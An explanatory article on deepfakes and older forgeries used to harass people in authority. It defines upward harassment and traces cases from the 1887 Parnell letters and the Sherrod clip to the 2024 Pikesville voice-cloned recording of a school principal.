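# Deepfakes used to harass teachers, officials, journalists and election workers

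## What counts as harassing someone in authority with synthetic media

Anna Voyce, principal of Ōtaua School in New Zealand's Waikato region, found TikTok videos that animated her photograph to make her appear to disparage the school and some of its pupils. The videos had been online for about 12 hours when she saw them, and TikTok took about 48 hours to remove them, according to Cook's *Students use AI to make pornographic images of teachers* (2026).

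Voyce's case is an example of people with little power using convincing fakes to harass those with some authority, either over them, as teachers have, or over public life, as elected officials, journalists and election workers have. Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real, identifiable person doing or saying something they did not do or say, so an AI picture of an imaginary headmaster is synthetic but not a deepfake. A cheapfake deceives without AI, by cutting or slowing a real clip, labelling it falsely, or staging a scene.

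### What the tools produce

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person's voice and a written text to produce speech in that voice, in words the person never spoke. A few seconds of audio are enough, according to *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for people whose speech is slurred by illness or injury. In one experiment, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

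Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body in an existing picture or video. It needs images of the target and footage of someone else doing what the fake will show. A related tool animates a still photograph so that the lips and expression match a soundtrack. A photograph was enough to make the videos of Voyce.

Image "undressing" software turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a picture of that person naked by inventing the body. The target need never have taken or shared an intimate photograph. Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) makes this point about pupils, and it applies equally to their teachers.

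Text-to-video software produces a scene from a written description. To show a real person, it usually also needs an image of them, unless they are famous enough for the model to have learned their face in training. Newer models generate sound together with the picture, and *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a way for such a model to copy a voice. Its experiments covered 30 English speakers and gave the model one reference clip and one written sentence at a time.

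These deepfakes are made from material that people in public-facing jobs provide in the course of their work, such as staff portraits, recorded assemblies and videos of council meetings. Voyce has since taken every staff picture off her school's website. Many of the tools cost little or nothing, take no technical skill and allow anonymous use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hany Farid, a professor who builds forensic tools for spotting deepfakes, said in July 2026 that deepfakes had become good enough to evade those tools, according to *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026).

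### Institutional authority

Institutional authority is power that comes with a post. A principal can discipline a pupil, and an election official can certify a count, because the rules of a school or a state attach those powers to the job. When the holder leaves, the powers pass to a successor. Fame, wealth and social rank do not by themselves give anyone these powers. A famous singer cannot suspend a pupil, and a rich parent may have more influence in town than the teacher who marks their child's essays but has no official say in the mark.

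This authority is also narrow. A teacher has it over the pupils in her school, but she has little power over them or anyone else in the supermarket or on TikTok. An election worker who takes the job for a single day has even less, perhaps only the authority to check names against a list.

Holding a position of authority does not protect someone from harassment. Women who supervise others are much more likely to experience sexual harassment at work than men or than women with less power, according to *Why power doesn't prevent sexual harassment*, a research summary from the Institute for Gender and the Economy. The harassers are mostly male co-workers and clients, and the proposed explanation is that powerful women threaten these men's place in the gender hierarchy. Someone can outrank another person in an organisation and still rank below them in another hierarchy.

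Journalists fit the definition least well, because they have authority in a looser sense than a principal does. Their job lets them publish in the name of a news organisation and help decide what a large audience hears, but they cannot grade, suspend, fine or certify anyone.

### Harassment that runs upward

Upward harassment, or contrapower harassment, is harassment of a person with institutional authority by someone with less of it. Researchers have studied it mostly at universities. Lampman (2012), in *Experiences with Student Incivility, Bullying, and Aggression*, begins with the familiar images of bullying and sexual harassment that contrapower harassment reverses: a big child menacing a small one in a schoolyard, and a boss extracting sexual favours from a subordinate.

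Katharine Benson introduced the idea that people can sexually harass those with authority over them in 1984. She was replying to Phyllis Crocker, whose analysis of how universities defined sexual harassment had not mentioned male students harassing women professors. As Rice recounts in *Growing the Problem of "Sexual Harassment"* (1999), Benson's examples included drawings and comments in teaching evaluations, hostile messages and obscene phone calls. Benson thought this kind of harassment had to be anonymous, because a professor who knew the student's identity could tell him to stop and punish him if he did not. Kathleen McKinney disagreed in 1990, because people also direct sexist remarks, propositions and physical advances at those above them, and nobody can make a physical advance anonymously.

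McKinney's view of the concept holds up better than Benson's. *UAA professor's research on contra-power harassment* (University of Alaska Anchorage, 2010) reports that about 30% of 399 faculty members in Alaska told Lampman a student had yelled or screamed at them, and few of those students can have been hiding who they were. Benson's reasoning still explains why anonymity helps this kind of attacker so much. A teacher can use her authority only on a pupil she can name, so attribution, which means finding out who made or first posted a fake, has to come first. A low-accountability actor is someone who is unlikely to be identified, or unlikely to be punished if identified. This may include a pupil using a throwaway account, or one whose name everybody knows but who is too young to prosecute.

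Later researchers widened the term well beyond sexual harassment. A 2016 definition by Lampman and three co-authors includes student behaviour that is rude or disrespectful, challenges a professor's authority, or involves bullying, threats or racial and sexual harassment. *Exploring organizational processes that enable contrapower harassment in academia*, which draws on interviews with 29 academics in the UK, uses the term in this wider sense and lists related terms such as "student incivility" and "teacher-directed violence". Lampman cited an American Psychological Association survey of 4,735 teachers to argue that the problem begins long before college.

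The wide definition also covers legitimate complaints. A student who complains that a professor marked an essay unfairly has challenged the professor's authority but has done nothing wrong. Rice worried in 1999 that a label which could cover practically any conduct would trivialise what it named, and that worry applies here. Criticising a principal, mocking one, or secretly recording one who really did say something vile may be unwelcome to the principal, but none of these involves a deepfake, and a definition that grouped them with deepfakes would protect office-holders from scrutiny.

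Researchers on bullying normally require that the bully be stronger than the victim, which seems to make it impossible for a child to bully a teacher. *Academic Contrapower Harassment & Cyberbullying* (2019) quotes the 2016 work's description of a harasser with "seemingly less power". The word "seemingly" matters because the harasser may have power of another kind. *A thematic analysis of adolescents' perceptions of cyberbullying and cyberaggression* (Smith, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which power online includes technical skill, anonymity, publicity and the victim's inability to control how far something spreads. A thirteen-year-old with no power in the school can therefore have nearly all of the power over a particular video.

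### Why one fake can be enough

Most definitions of bullying and harassment include repetition, and researchers disagree about whether posting a single fake can qualify. *Divergent Perceptual Processes on Cyberbullying Between Victims and Aggressors* reports that some look for a continuing stream of insults or threats, while others argue that a single post that spreads out of control hurts the victim repeatedly, much as a stream would. The University of Winchester's *Criteria*, guidance on recognising cyberbullying, goes further and treats any online post as repetition, since others can view and forward it. That seems too broad, because it would include a clip that three friends watched and nobody forwarded.

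Under French criminal law, harassment normally takes at least two acts, according to justice.fr's court leaflet *Harcèlement et Justice* (2025). Since a law of 3 August 2018, someone who acted only once can also be convicted in two cases. In the first, several people target the same victim together, at the instigation of one of them. In the second, several people target the victim one after another without a plan, but each knows that the acts add up to a repetition.

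France's highest court for criminal cases applied the rule about uncoordinated attacks in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 23-80.806* (2024). A man had posted a hostile message about a young woman, using her first name as a hashtag, during two days in which she received thousands of insults and threats over her videos about Islam. The court upheld his conviction, ruling that the lower court did not have to identify and date everyone else's messages or check that she had read his.

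As the leaflet words it, this rule applies more easily to people who join a pile-on than to the person who starts it. Someone who makes a fake and posts it only once has not joined a repetition, because none existed yet, so a prosecutor would need a second act or a concerted attack. The law also protects some people in authority more than others. Harassing an elected official carries a heavier maximum sentence than the basic offence. School harassment is a separate and more severe offence, but it covers only victims who are pupils, so a teacher harassed by a pupil has to rely on the more general offences.

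The definition of harassment should include the person who makes a fake, because each person who reposts it, or threatens its target because of it, commits a new act against the same victim using means the maker supplied. The faked recording of the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland was a single file, and death threats began to pour in after a former pupil with 900,000 followers on X shared it, as Kushner recounts in *Welcome to Fakesville*. That account was an amplifier, meaning an account or outlet with a large audience that spreads a fake it did not make. A single fake therefore counts as harassment when other people repeat it. A fake that nobody repeats may still be cruel and may break other laws.

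### Framing fakes and degrading fakes

The videos of Voyce were framing fakes, which are made to be believed and to serve as evidence of misconduct. They were believable, and she worried about what people would think of her and of the school. A degrading fake humiliates its target whether or not anyone believes it. *Dealing with Deepfakes* (2026), a guide from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, draws this distinction between deepfakes that put false statements in a journalist's mouth and those that aim to humiliate, such as pictures of journalists as pigs or jihadists and pornographic images of women reporters. Patrick Walsh, an Auckland headmaster, told Cook that some of the nude images of teachers he had heard about were "quite clearly fake", yet the images still distressed the teachers.

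The two kinds call for different remedies. Proof that a recording is fake answers the accusation in it, as long as the proof reaches the people who heard the recording, but a degrading fake contains no claim to disprove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about child sexual abuse material, which does harm even when everyone correctly identifies it as AI-generated, so better detection alone cannot solve the problem.

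Some fakes both humiliate and frame their target. For example, a realistic nude video passed off as a leak from a teacher's private account humiliates her and accuses her of something that could get her fired. A fake that pupils made as a joke can also become a framing fake if a parent later sees it without knowing it was a joke. Framing fakes also help the guilty, because once the public knows that recordings can be fabricated, an official caught by a genuine recording can call it a fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

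### Four tests

Four tests mark off the upward use of deepfakes from other abuses that rely on the same tools.

- The target holds a post that carries authority.
- The attacker has less institutional power than the target, in the institution where the target holds the post.
- The attacker aims the fake at that person, and does not merely borrow the person's likeness to get at somebody else.
- The attack concerns the post or exploits it. It may allege misconduct in the job, try to drive the person out of it, or draw its force from the position.

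A fake can pass all four tests and still not be harassment, because harassment also requires harm and repetition. For example, a citizen's plainly comic deepfake of a prime minister passes all four, but most people would call it satire. With that caution, here are the results for six hypothetical cases.

| Case | Holds a post | Attacker has less power | Aimed at the person | Concerns or exploits the post | Result |
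|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil fakes a teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Employee fakes a manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Party fakes an opponent | Only if in office | Usually not | Yes | Only if in office | Usually fails |
| Foreign state poses as a local citizen to fake an election official | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Fraudster borrows a newsreader's face | Yes, loosely | Yes | No | Yes | Fails |
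| Colleague fakes a colleague | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps | Fails |

A pupil's nude deepfake of a teacher counts even if it alleges nothing about her work, because it gets its force from her having to face the class the next morning. A real example of the employee's case is Pikesville, where police charged the school's athletic director over the faked recording of the principal (Education Week, 2024). An athletic director has some authority of his own, but the test is whether he has less power than the target.

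A political party's deepfake of an opponent usually doesn't count as harassing someone in authority, because the two are rivals. The target may be a challenger who holds no post, or an opposition politician with less institutional power than the governing party that made the fake. A fringe party with no seats that fakes a sitting minister would count, though, and on paper it would look much like an angry citizen doing the same thing.

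Harassment by a colleague falls outside this category if the target has no authority over the harasser. The OECD's *Teacher Forced to Quit After Colleague Creates and Distributes Deepfake Pornography*, an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that a UK primary school teacher left her job after a colleague made pornographic deepfakes of her and put them online. She had authority over her pupils but, as far as the entry shows, none over him, so this was harassment between peers. The harm to her was still as severe as in many cases where the target had authority over the harasser.

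A fraudster who puts a newsreader's face in a deepfake advertisement wants the viewers' money and isn't trying to harm the newsreader. The newsreader suffers too, often learning of the fake from relatives or from angry strangers who have lost money, but that harm is a by-product of the fraud.

A foreign state that targets a county election official with a deepfake is the hard case for a test based on whether the harasser has less power than the target. It has no formal power inside the election office, so by that measure it passes. But it also has a budget, intelligence services and little to fear from a county prosecutor, and counting it as weak would make the test meaningless. Its aim is also unclear, since it may care nothing about the official and only want voters to distrust the count. The official who finds the video may think a neighbour with a grudge made it, and she cannot apply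 the test until somebody has traced the account.

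## Forged letters, edited video and fake profiles before generative AI

Fakes aimed at people in public life are much older than AI. Four well-documented cases, from 1887 to 2020, relied on traced handwriting, an edited video, free web pages and real footage presented with a false story. These cases provide a baseline for judging what deepfakes add.

### The Parnell letters, 1887–1889

Charles Stewart Parnell led the Irish Parliamentary Party, which wanted Ireland to govern itself. On 18 April 1887 *The Times* of London printed a facsimile of a letter that bore his signature and the date 15 May 1882. Nine days before that date, assassins in Dublin's Phoenix Park had stabbed to death Lord Frederick Cavendish, the British minister responsible for Ireland, and Thomas Burke, his senior official. Parnell had publicly condemned the murders, but in the letter he seemed to take this back, writing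 that Burke "got no more than his deserts".

The forger was Richard Pigott, a Dublin journalist who had once sold a newspaper to Parnell and badly needed money. He had sidelines in blackmail and pornography, according to the historian F. S. L. Lyons, quoted in The Irish Times' *Under a bad spell*. Pigott owned genuine letters from Parnell and his associate Patrick Egan. He held them against a window and traced phrases and signatures from them, according to a March 1889 news dispatch in *The Parnell Commission*, on New Zealand's online newspaper archive Papers Past.

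The letters cost almost nothing to forge, but other people spent a lot of money getting them into print. Edward Houston, secretary of a group that campaigned against Irish self-government, paid Pigott a guinea a day to look for evidence against Parnell. He then met Pigott in a Paris hotel and paid £500 for the first batch of letters, plus a hundred guineas to Pigott himself, according to Chapters of Dublin's *The Forgeries Commission*, a first-hand account by a journalist on Parnell's side. Pigott claimed the sellers were waiting downstairs. Houston did not go to look, and he later agreed under questioning that he had wanted to stay ignorant. *The Times* paid Houston £1,000 in May 1887 and nearly £2,000 more as further letters arrived. Its manager admitted he had never asked where they came from.

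W. T. Stead, editor of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, had been warier. He told Houston that he had recently lost £8,000 over a sensational story and did not want to risk another uncertain one, according to Papers Past. *The Times* had a political reason to take the risk. On the day it printed the facsimile, the House of Commons was due to vote on a bill giving the government stronger police powers in Ireland. The newspaper's manager later admitted in court that he had chosen the date for that reason, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record of debates.

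Parnell called the letter a forgery on the day it appeared, but it took him 22 months to prove it. He asked for a committee of MPs to investigate. The government refused, and offered instead to have the Attorney General, Sir Richard Webster, prosecute the newspaper on his behalf. Webster later represented the newspaper in court. The Spectator's *News of the Week* blamed Parnell's "unaccountable obstinacy" in refusing to go to an ordinary court. That criticism seems unfair, because Webster had declared in a related libel trial in 1888 that *The Times* would never name its supplier, so a jury would have had little evidence except the opinions of handwriting experts.

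The government eventually set up a commission of three judges to investigate much more than the letters, and it sat for months before hearing evidence about them in February 1889. Egan had noticed the misspelling "hesitency" in one of the forgeries and recognised it as Pigott's. Parnell's barrister, Sir Charles Russell, asked Pigott to write down several words, including "hesitancy", and Pigott misspelled it the same way. Russell also showed that some of the forged letters repeated whole phrases from genuine ones and had the same day and month but a different year. Pigott confessed to an MP, fled to Madrid and shot himself when the police found him. *The Times* withdrew the letters and apologised.

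In November 1888 Pigott wrote letters that undermined his own value as a witness, and the newspaper's solicitor had a copy of one for three months before Pigott testified, according to Hansard. Webster disputed how damning they were. Russell said he learned of the letters only after Pigott had fled.

Parnell accepted £5,000 in damages, and the affair cost *The Times* about £200,000 in all. The newspaper told its proprietors that it was suspending the usual dividend, according to an MP's question in Hansard. In March 1890, after the judges had found all of Pigott's letters to be forgeries, the Conservative MP Sir William Marriott still told a public meeting that "Disproof of the letters did not disprove the charge." He added that a forgery might be a copy of a real document. When Irish MPs complained, he said that much of his speech had been banter, according to Hansard.

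### The Sherrod clip, 2010

Shirley Sherrod ran the US Department of Agriculture's rural development work in Georgia. In March 2010 she told a meeting of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, about a white farmer who had asked for her help in 1986, long before she joined the department. She admitted that she had held back at first, but said she had gone on to work hard to save his farm and had learned from the experience that poverty mattered more than race.

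On 19 July the conservative publisher Andrew Breitbart posted on his website an extract of 2 minutes and 36 seconds from a 43-minute speech by Shirley Sherrod, according to Courthouse News' *Shirley Sherrod Sues Blogger for Defamation*. Slides added to the video accused her of discriminating against people because of their race, according to the Digital Media Law Project's summary of her lawsuit. Anyone could have made these edits with ordinary software. Breitbart said he had not edited the extract and did not have the whole speech.

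Sherrod had emailed the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, about the video several days earlier, but she had the address wrong and the message never reached him, Time reported. On the day the clip appeared, officials pressed her to resign, and she did so before any television programme had shown it. She said one of them told her the story would be on Glenn Beck's show that night. The White House disputed this, and the show did not cover it. Vilsack had acted after reading a transcript of the clip, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). The NAACP condemned her that evening, although its local chapter had arranged the filming of the speech.

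The correction took two days. The farmer and his wife defended Sherrod on television, and the NAACP obtained the full recording, published it and retracted its criticism. On 21 July the administration publicly apologised and offered her a job, which she turned down in August, the Associated Press (2010) reported. Vilsack took full responsibility and said that the White House had not pressed him. Legal Insurrection's *Newly released emails show White House misled about involvement* cites an email, released later in her lawsuit, that described him as "waiting for the go-ahead" from the White House.

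The clip left out Sherrod's efforts to save the farm, and the post around it wrongly placed the episode during her time as a federal official. Breitbart later agreed that the clip had taken her words out of context. Some conservatives still deny that it misled anybody. Legal Insurrection's *Shirley Sherrod case settled* (2015) argues that Breitbart did nothing wrong and that any fault lay with the department. The argument has some merit, since the clip did touch on the lesson she drew and nobody forced the department to act within hours.

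Sherrod sued Breitbart and one of his colleagues in 2011. Breitbart died the following year, and she settled with his estate and the colleague in 2015 on confidential terms, according to Agri-Pulse (2015). She had also sued an unnamed person who her lawyers believed had given Breitbart the video. That person was still unidentified in 2013, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court says suit testing blogger's rights can go on*, and may well never have paid any damages.

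### Principals on MySpace, 2005–2011

Pupils made fake profiles of their principals on MySpace, then the most popular social network in the United States. Two disputes over these profiles, both from Pennsylvania, went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

In December 2005 Justin Layshock, a 17-year-old senior at Hickory High School, used his grandmother's computer to make a fake profile of his principal, Eric Trosch. He copied Trosch's photograph from the school district's website and filled in a questionnaire as if he were Trosch. The answers joked about Trosch's size, mentioning a "big keg" behind his desk and a "big" appetite for steroids. Layshock shared the page with friends, and it soon reached most of the school. Three other profiles of Trosch, cruder than Layshock's, appeared at about the same time. Trosch heard about the profiles from his daughter, a pupil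 at the school, and found them degrading.

Layshock admitted what he had done and apologised. The school suspended him for ten days, moved him to a programme for disruptive pupils and barred him from his graduation ceremony. The Third Circuit later remarked on the irony that the school punished only Layshock, who had made the mildest of the four profiles and was the only pupil to apologise.

J.S., an eighth-grader at Blue Mountain Middle School, resented her principal, James McGonigle, for twice disciplining her for breaking the dress code. On a Sunday in March 2007, she and a friend made a fake MySpace profile of him. It used his official photograph from the district's website but did not name him or the school. It presented him as a principal in Alabama and insinuated, in obscene language, that he made sexual advances to pupils and their parents. The next day J.S. restricted the profile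 to about 22 friends. The school's computers blocked MySpace, and the only copy known to have reached the building was a printout that McGonigle had asked another pupil to bring him. He had the profile taken down and suspended both girls for ten days.

The parents of Layshock and J.S. sued, arguing that the schools had violated their children's right to free speech. Under *Tinker v. Des Moines*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, a public school may punish speech that substantially disrupts its work or that the school can reasonably expect will do so. Two Third Circuit panels reached opposite results in the two cases on the same day in 2010. The full court reheard both cases and ruled for both pupils on 13 June 2011.

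Layshock won unanimously. His school had stopped arguing that the profile caused a substantial disruption and claimed instead that he had brought his conduct onto school grounds by taking the photograph from the district's website. The judges rejected this. J.S. won by eight votes to six. The majority assumed that *Tinker* applied to what she did at home, and found no disruption serious enough to justify the suspension. They reasoned that the profile was so outrageous that no reasonable person could have taken it seriously, and that nobody had. The dissenters replied that accusing a principal of sexual misconduct with children is serious, and that the school did not have to wait for harm to occur.

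The majority's reasoning depends on the fake being unbelievable, as a page of schoolyard obscenities signed by an imaginary principal from Alabama was. The ruling therefore gives little protection to a pupil who makes a convincing deepfake, such as a realistic recording of McGonigle propositioning a pupil. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, and first ruled on pupils' off-campus posts in 2021.

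### Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, 2020–2025

After the November 2020 presidential election, staff in Fulton County, Georgia, counted absentee ballots in an Atlanta sports arena. Shaye Moss worked for the county's elections department, and her mother, Ruby Freeman, was a temporary worker on the count. On 3 December, lawyers for President Trump's campaign showed Georgia state senators extracts from the arena's security video. The lawyers said that workers had waited for observers to leave and then pulled suitcases of illegal ballots from under a table.

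The footage was unaltered but falsely described. Investigators for the secretary of state, a Republican, watched the longer footage and found that the "suitcases" were ordinary ballot containers, which staff had packed earlier that evening when they thought they were stopping for the night. State officials said so publicly within days. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, nevertheless told another hearing that Freeman and Moss had passed USB drives to each other like drug dealers. Moss later testified that her mother had handed her a ginger mint. In a phone call to the secretary of state on 2 January 2021, Trump named Freeman 18 times and called her a "professional vote scammer".

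In June 2022, Moss described the consequences to the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. Strangers sent her racist threats, and one told her to be glad it was 2020 and not 1920. Others turned up at her grandmother's house and tried to push their way in to make a citizen's arrest. Freeman left her home for about two months on the FBI's advice. She told the committee that she did not feel safe anywhere. Moss gave up election work in 2022.

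Georgia's election board closed its investigation in June 2023 and found the allegations false. By then the women had sued Giuliani for defamation. He conceded, for the purposes of the case, that his statements were false, and the judge held him liable after he failed to hand over evidence. In December 2023 a jury in Washington awarded the women about $148 million. Giuliani filed for bankruptcy within a week, and in January 2025 he settled on terms that let him keep his homes. Two right-wing outlets that had repeated the story, One America News and the Gateway Pundit, also settled. President Biden gave Freeman and Moss the Presidential Citizens Medal in 2023, and Trump gave Giuliani the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2026.

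Giuliani and Trump had far more power than a temporary ballot counter, so their part in the harassment was not upward. The strangers who phoned and came to the door did harass upward, because they had less power over an election than the women they threatened. Most of them were anonymous, and they would probably never have heard of Ruby Freeman without the president's lawyer.

### Cheapfakes

Paris and Donovan (2019) coined the term "cheap fakes" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*. They applied it only to audiovisual material and placed it on a spectrum of technical sophistication, with deepfakes at the other end. The Sherrod clip is a cheap fake made by cutting, and the Georgia video is one made by relabelling. Pigott's letters and the MySpace profiles are not audiovisual manipulation in this sense, though they all attached invented words to something genuine, either a signature or a staff photograph.

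They argued that deepfakes are no new threat to democracy, because deception has never needed advanced tools, and that decisions about what counts as evidence have long protected people who already have power. The first 22 months of Parnell's case support this. The forgery was credible because a great newspaper printed it, and his opponents in government chose the judges who would examine it. But those judges cleared him, and an American jury later found against a former mayor of New York in favour of two election workers, which fits the argument less well. Official judgments on evidence did correct these fakes, but they came late and cost a great deal.

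The claim that deepfakes are nothing new was easier to defend in 2019, when making a good one still took technical skill and many images of the target. Comparisons with older cases now need to consider which parts of those cases depended on fakes being hard to make.

### What generative AI changes and what it leaves alone

| | Parnell letters | Sherrod clip | MySpace profiles | Georgia video | With generative AI |
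|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Tracing handwriting | Basic video editing | Filling in a web page | Choosing extracts and misdescribing them | Much less skill for a convincing fake |
| Cost | Almost nothing to make; Houston paid over £600 | Almost nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing | Little change, except for fakes that used to need experts |
| Source material | Genuine letters | Recording of a real speech | Staff photograph | Footage of a real count | A photograph or a few seconds of speech; no real event |
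| Amplifier | *The Times* | Breitbart's website, then the press | Classmates | Campaign lawyers, the president, friendly outlets | Still necessary for wide harm |
| Time to exposure | 22 months | 2 days | None needed, since nobody believed them | Days for officials; 3 years to a verdict | Probably longer where no original exists |
| Remedy | Apology and £5,000 | Apology, job offer, confidential settlement | Suspensions, which the court ruled unlawful | $148 million verdict, then a settlement | Same laws, but they still need a name |

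By 2010 a person with a suitable recording could already ruin a career without spending anything, so the lower cost of fakes is a less important change than it seems. The older methods could not cheaply produce a good fake without such a recording. The attack on Sherrod depended on her having told a story that sounded bad when cut short, and the attack on the election workers depended on footage of them pulling containers from under a table. A principal who had never said anything resembling a racist rant was fairly safe from this sort of attack. Voice cloning removes that protection, as the faked recording at Pikesville showed.

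Layshock and J.S. could reach their schoolmates as easily as pupils can today, but what they made looked like a teenager's joke. With current software and no more skill, they could make something that a parent or school board would have to investigate.

Fakes based on real material can also be exposed by comparison with the original. This happened with each of the older fakes that people believed, through the NAACP's full recording, the arena's longer footage, and the genuine letters whose phrases Pigott had copied. *Deepfakes*, a paper on managing the risks, advises organisations to record original content so that they can deny fakes. This works for a public speech but helps much less when a teacher is accused over a private conversation that never took place, because there is no fuller version to publish. She has to prove that nothing happened, or rely on forensic analysis of the file.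 Such analysis looks for flaws comparable to Pigott's spelling mistakes, but each new generation of tools leaves fewer of them.

The people who did the most damage in these cases usually had prominence or an existing audience, which generative AI does not supply. *The Times* paid for Pigott's letters and timed their release to sway a vote, Breitbart already had a readership, and the story about Freeman and Moss came from the president's lawyers. Officials can also amplify a fake, as the Agriculture Department did when it forced Sherrod out before the clip had been on television. The MySpace pages had no such backer and mostly stayed within their schools. They were also the least believable of the four, so this comparison cannot show whether they stayed there because they lacked a backer or because they were less convincing. A convincing fake made by a pupil and not picked up by anyone with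 a large audience would be a better test.

Legal remedies worked best against defendants who were easy to find. Parnell could sue a London newspaper, and Freeman and Moss could sue a former mayor with property to seize. Sherrod could sue Breitbart, but not the person who gave him the video, because her lawyers did not know who that was.

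## Fake recordings that accuse school leaders of misconduct

The best-documented fake recording made to frame a school leader is the January 2024 recording of Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore. The words in it were invented, unlike those in the Sherrod clip.

### The quarrel behind the Pikesville recording

Pikesville High, in a mainly white suburb with a large Jewish community, had about 900 pupils, most of them Black. Eiswert, who is white, had run the school since 2021. Dazhon Darien, who is Black, became its athletic director in 2023. He soon tried to fire a coach without approval, and Eiswert reprimanded him for it.

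Eiswert then discovered that Darien had put through a $1,916 payment to his roommate, the junior varsity basketball coach, for work as an assistant girls' soccer coach. Neither the players nor the other coaches had seen the man on the field, according to Kushner. Eiswert opened an inquiry in December 2023 and told Darien that the school might not renew his contract, according to Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024).

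*'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that, according to prosecutors, Darien subscribed to a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private office conversation he had with Eiswert in 2023. Such subscriptions cost a few dollars a month at the time. Someone then edited the result and added background noise. The cloned voice complained of "ungrateful Black kids" and said that a complaint from "one more Jew" would make him "join the other side". It also named staff who it said should never have been hired. One was "DJ", Darien's nickname, so he appeared to be one of the clip's victims.

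### From three inboxes to two million views

On the evening of 16 January, an unfamiliar Gmail account sent the file to three staff members, including Darien. Another recipient, whom the voice had also disparaged, forwarded it to the press, the NAACP and a pupil "who she knew would rapidly spread the message", according to police documents that The Banner reported. Police did not charge her.

The next day a Baltimore crime account on Instagram posted the clip to its roughly 240,000 followers. At 5 p.m. DeRay McKesson, an early supporter of Black Lives Matter whom Eiswert had once taught, shared it on X and called for Eiswert to lose his job and his teaching licence. Within hours one version was heading for two million views, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

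The clip was audio only, so it had no visual flaws, and it contained staff names and school jargon that an outsider would not know. Alfie Malone, a part-time postman and podcaster in Baltimore, compared it with genuine recordings of Eiswert, thought the voices matched, and shared it. Comparing voices is a sensible check against an impressionist but nearly useless against a voice clone, because the software copies the voice. Malone also told the BBC that the words fitted the racism he had experienced at school and at work.

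Eiswert's union immediately said the clip was probably AI-generated. When The Banner published this, many readers took it for an excuse and grew angrier, according to the BBC. Eiswert was innocent, but much of the public did not believe him when he said the recording was fake. This is the reverse of the liar's dividend, in which guilty people escape blame by calling real recordings fake.

By eight that evening, a county detective was at Eiswert's door with officers who stayed to guard his family because of death threats. So many angry people called the school that parents with routine questions struggled to get through. Teachers who thought the recording was genuine feared that someone had hidden microphones in the building, and one began making sensitive calls from a car. The recording was fake, but Law&Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'* reports that Eiswert later alleged that Darien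 had secretly recorded that office conversation. If he did, the teachers' fear had some basis.

### How the police traced it

Baltimore County's school district put Eiswert on paid leave and sent administrators to run the school. He told detectives on the first day that he had never said those words and that he suspected AI and Darien were involved. The colleague he seemed to be addressing in the recording also told them the conversation never took place.

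Detectives subpoenaed the Gmail account's records. The records led to a mobile phone in Darien's name and an internet connection linked to his grandmother, according to Kushner. The school's network logs showed that he had searched for AI tools between 18 December and 15 January.

Catalin Grigoras, a forensic analyst at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content in the file and signs that a person had edited it afterwards. His team noticed that the speaker never seemed to breathe, and that the sound sometimes fell completely silent, where a real microphone would have left faint electrical noise. Hany Farid, whom the police also consulted, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. As reported, his finding does not establish that AI generated the speech, because genuine speech can be spliced too. Other specialists whom The Banner consulted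 in March ran the file through several detection tools. All the tools pointed to a fake, but the specialists would not call the result certain.

Forensic work discredited the recording, and account records linked it to Darien. Police arrested him on 25 April 2024, 99 days after the clip went viral. Airport security had stopped him on his way to Houston because of a gun in his luggage, and officers who ran his name found the warrant. He faced charges of theft, stalking, disrupting school operations and retaliating against a witness, according to the Baltimore County Police Department's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024).

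The strongest evidence came after police got into Darien's phone, which took nine months even though they had a warrant. They learned of the voice-cloning account and a search for "AI Voice Cloning", and found that he had uploaded a file named "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" to his email.

On 28 April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disturbing school operations. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors could prove their case but does not admit guilt. The offence carries at most six months in jail, and the judge sentenced him to four. In November 2026 he received a 20-year federal sentence for separate conduct, the sexual exploitation of boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). Baltimore County's chief prosecutor, Scott Shellenberger, wanted a law aimed at AI impersonation,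 but a Maryland bill to create one failed in 2025, according to Newsday.

### What the recording did to Eiswert and Albert

Eiswert did not return to Pikesville High. The district made him principal of Sparrows Point Middle School starting in July 2024, according to KTVZ's *Former Pikesville High School Principal framed in racist AI recording*. McKesson admitted that the clip had fooled him, the Taipei Times (2024) reported, but his post was still online that August.

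The accusation stayed with some people even after the recording was exposed as fake. A woman who lived opposite the school talked to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though the clip were real, until her husband reminded her that it was not. She said she was still angry about it. The judge who sentenced Darien said a good part of the community would always see Eiswert differently.

In January 2025 Eiswert sued Darien and the school district. He argued that the district should never have hired Darien, whose job applications contained at least 29 false claims by The Banner's count. He also accused the district of letting the public believe the recording was real. According to K-12 Dive's summary of the lawsuit, his union had told the district that forensic experts thought the clip was fraudulent and possibly made with AI. The parties settled that year on undisclosed terms, The Banner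 reported.

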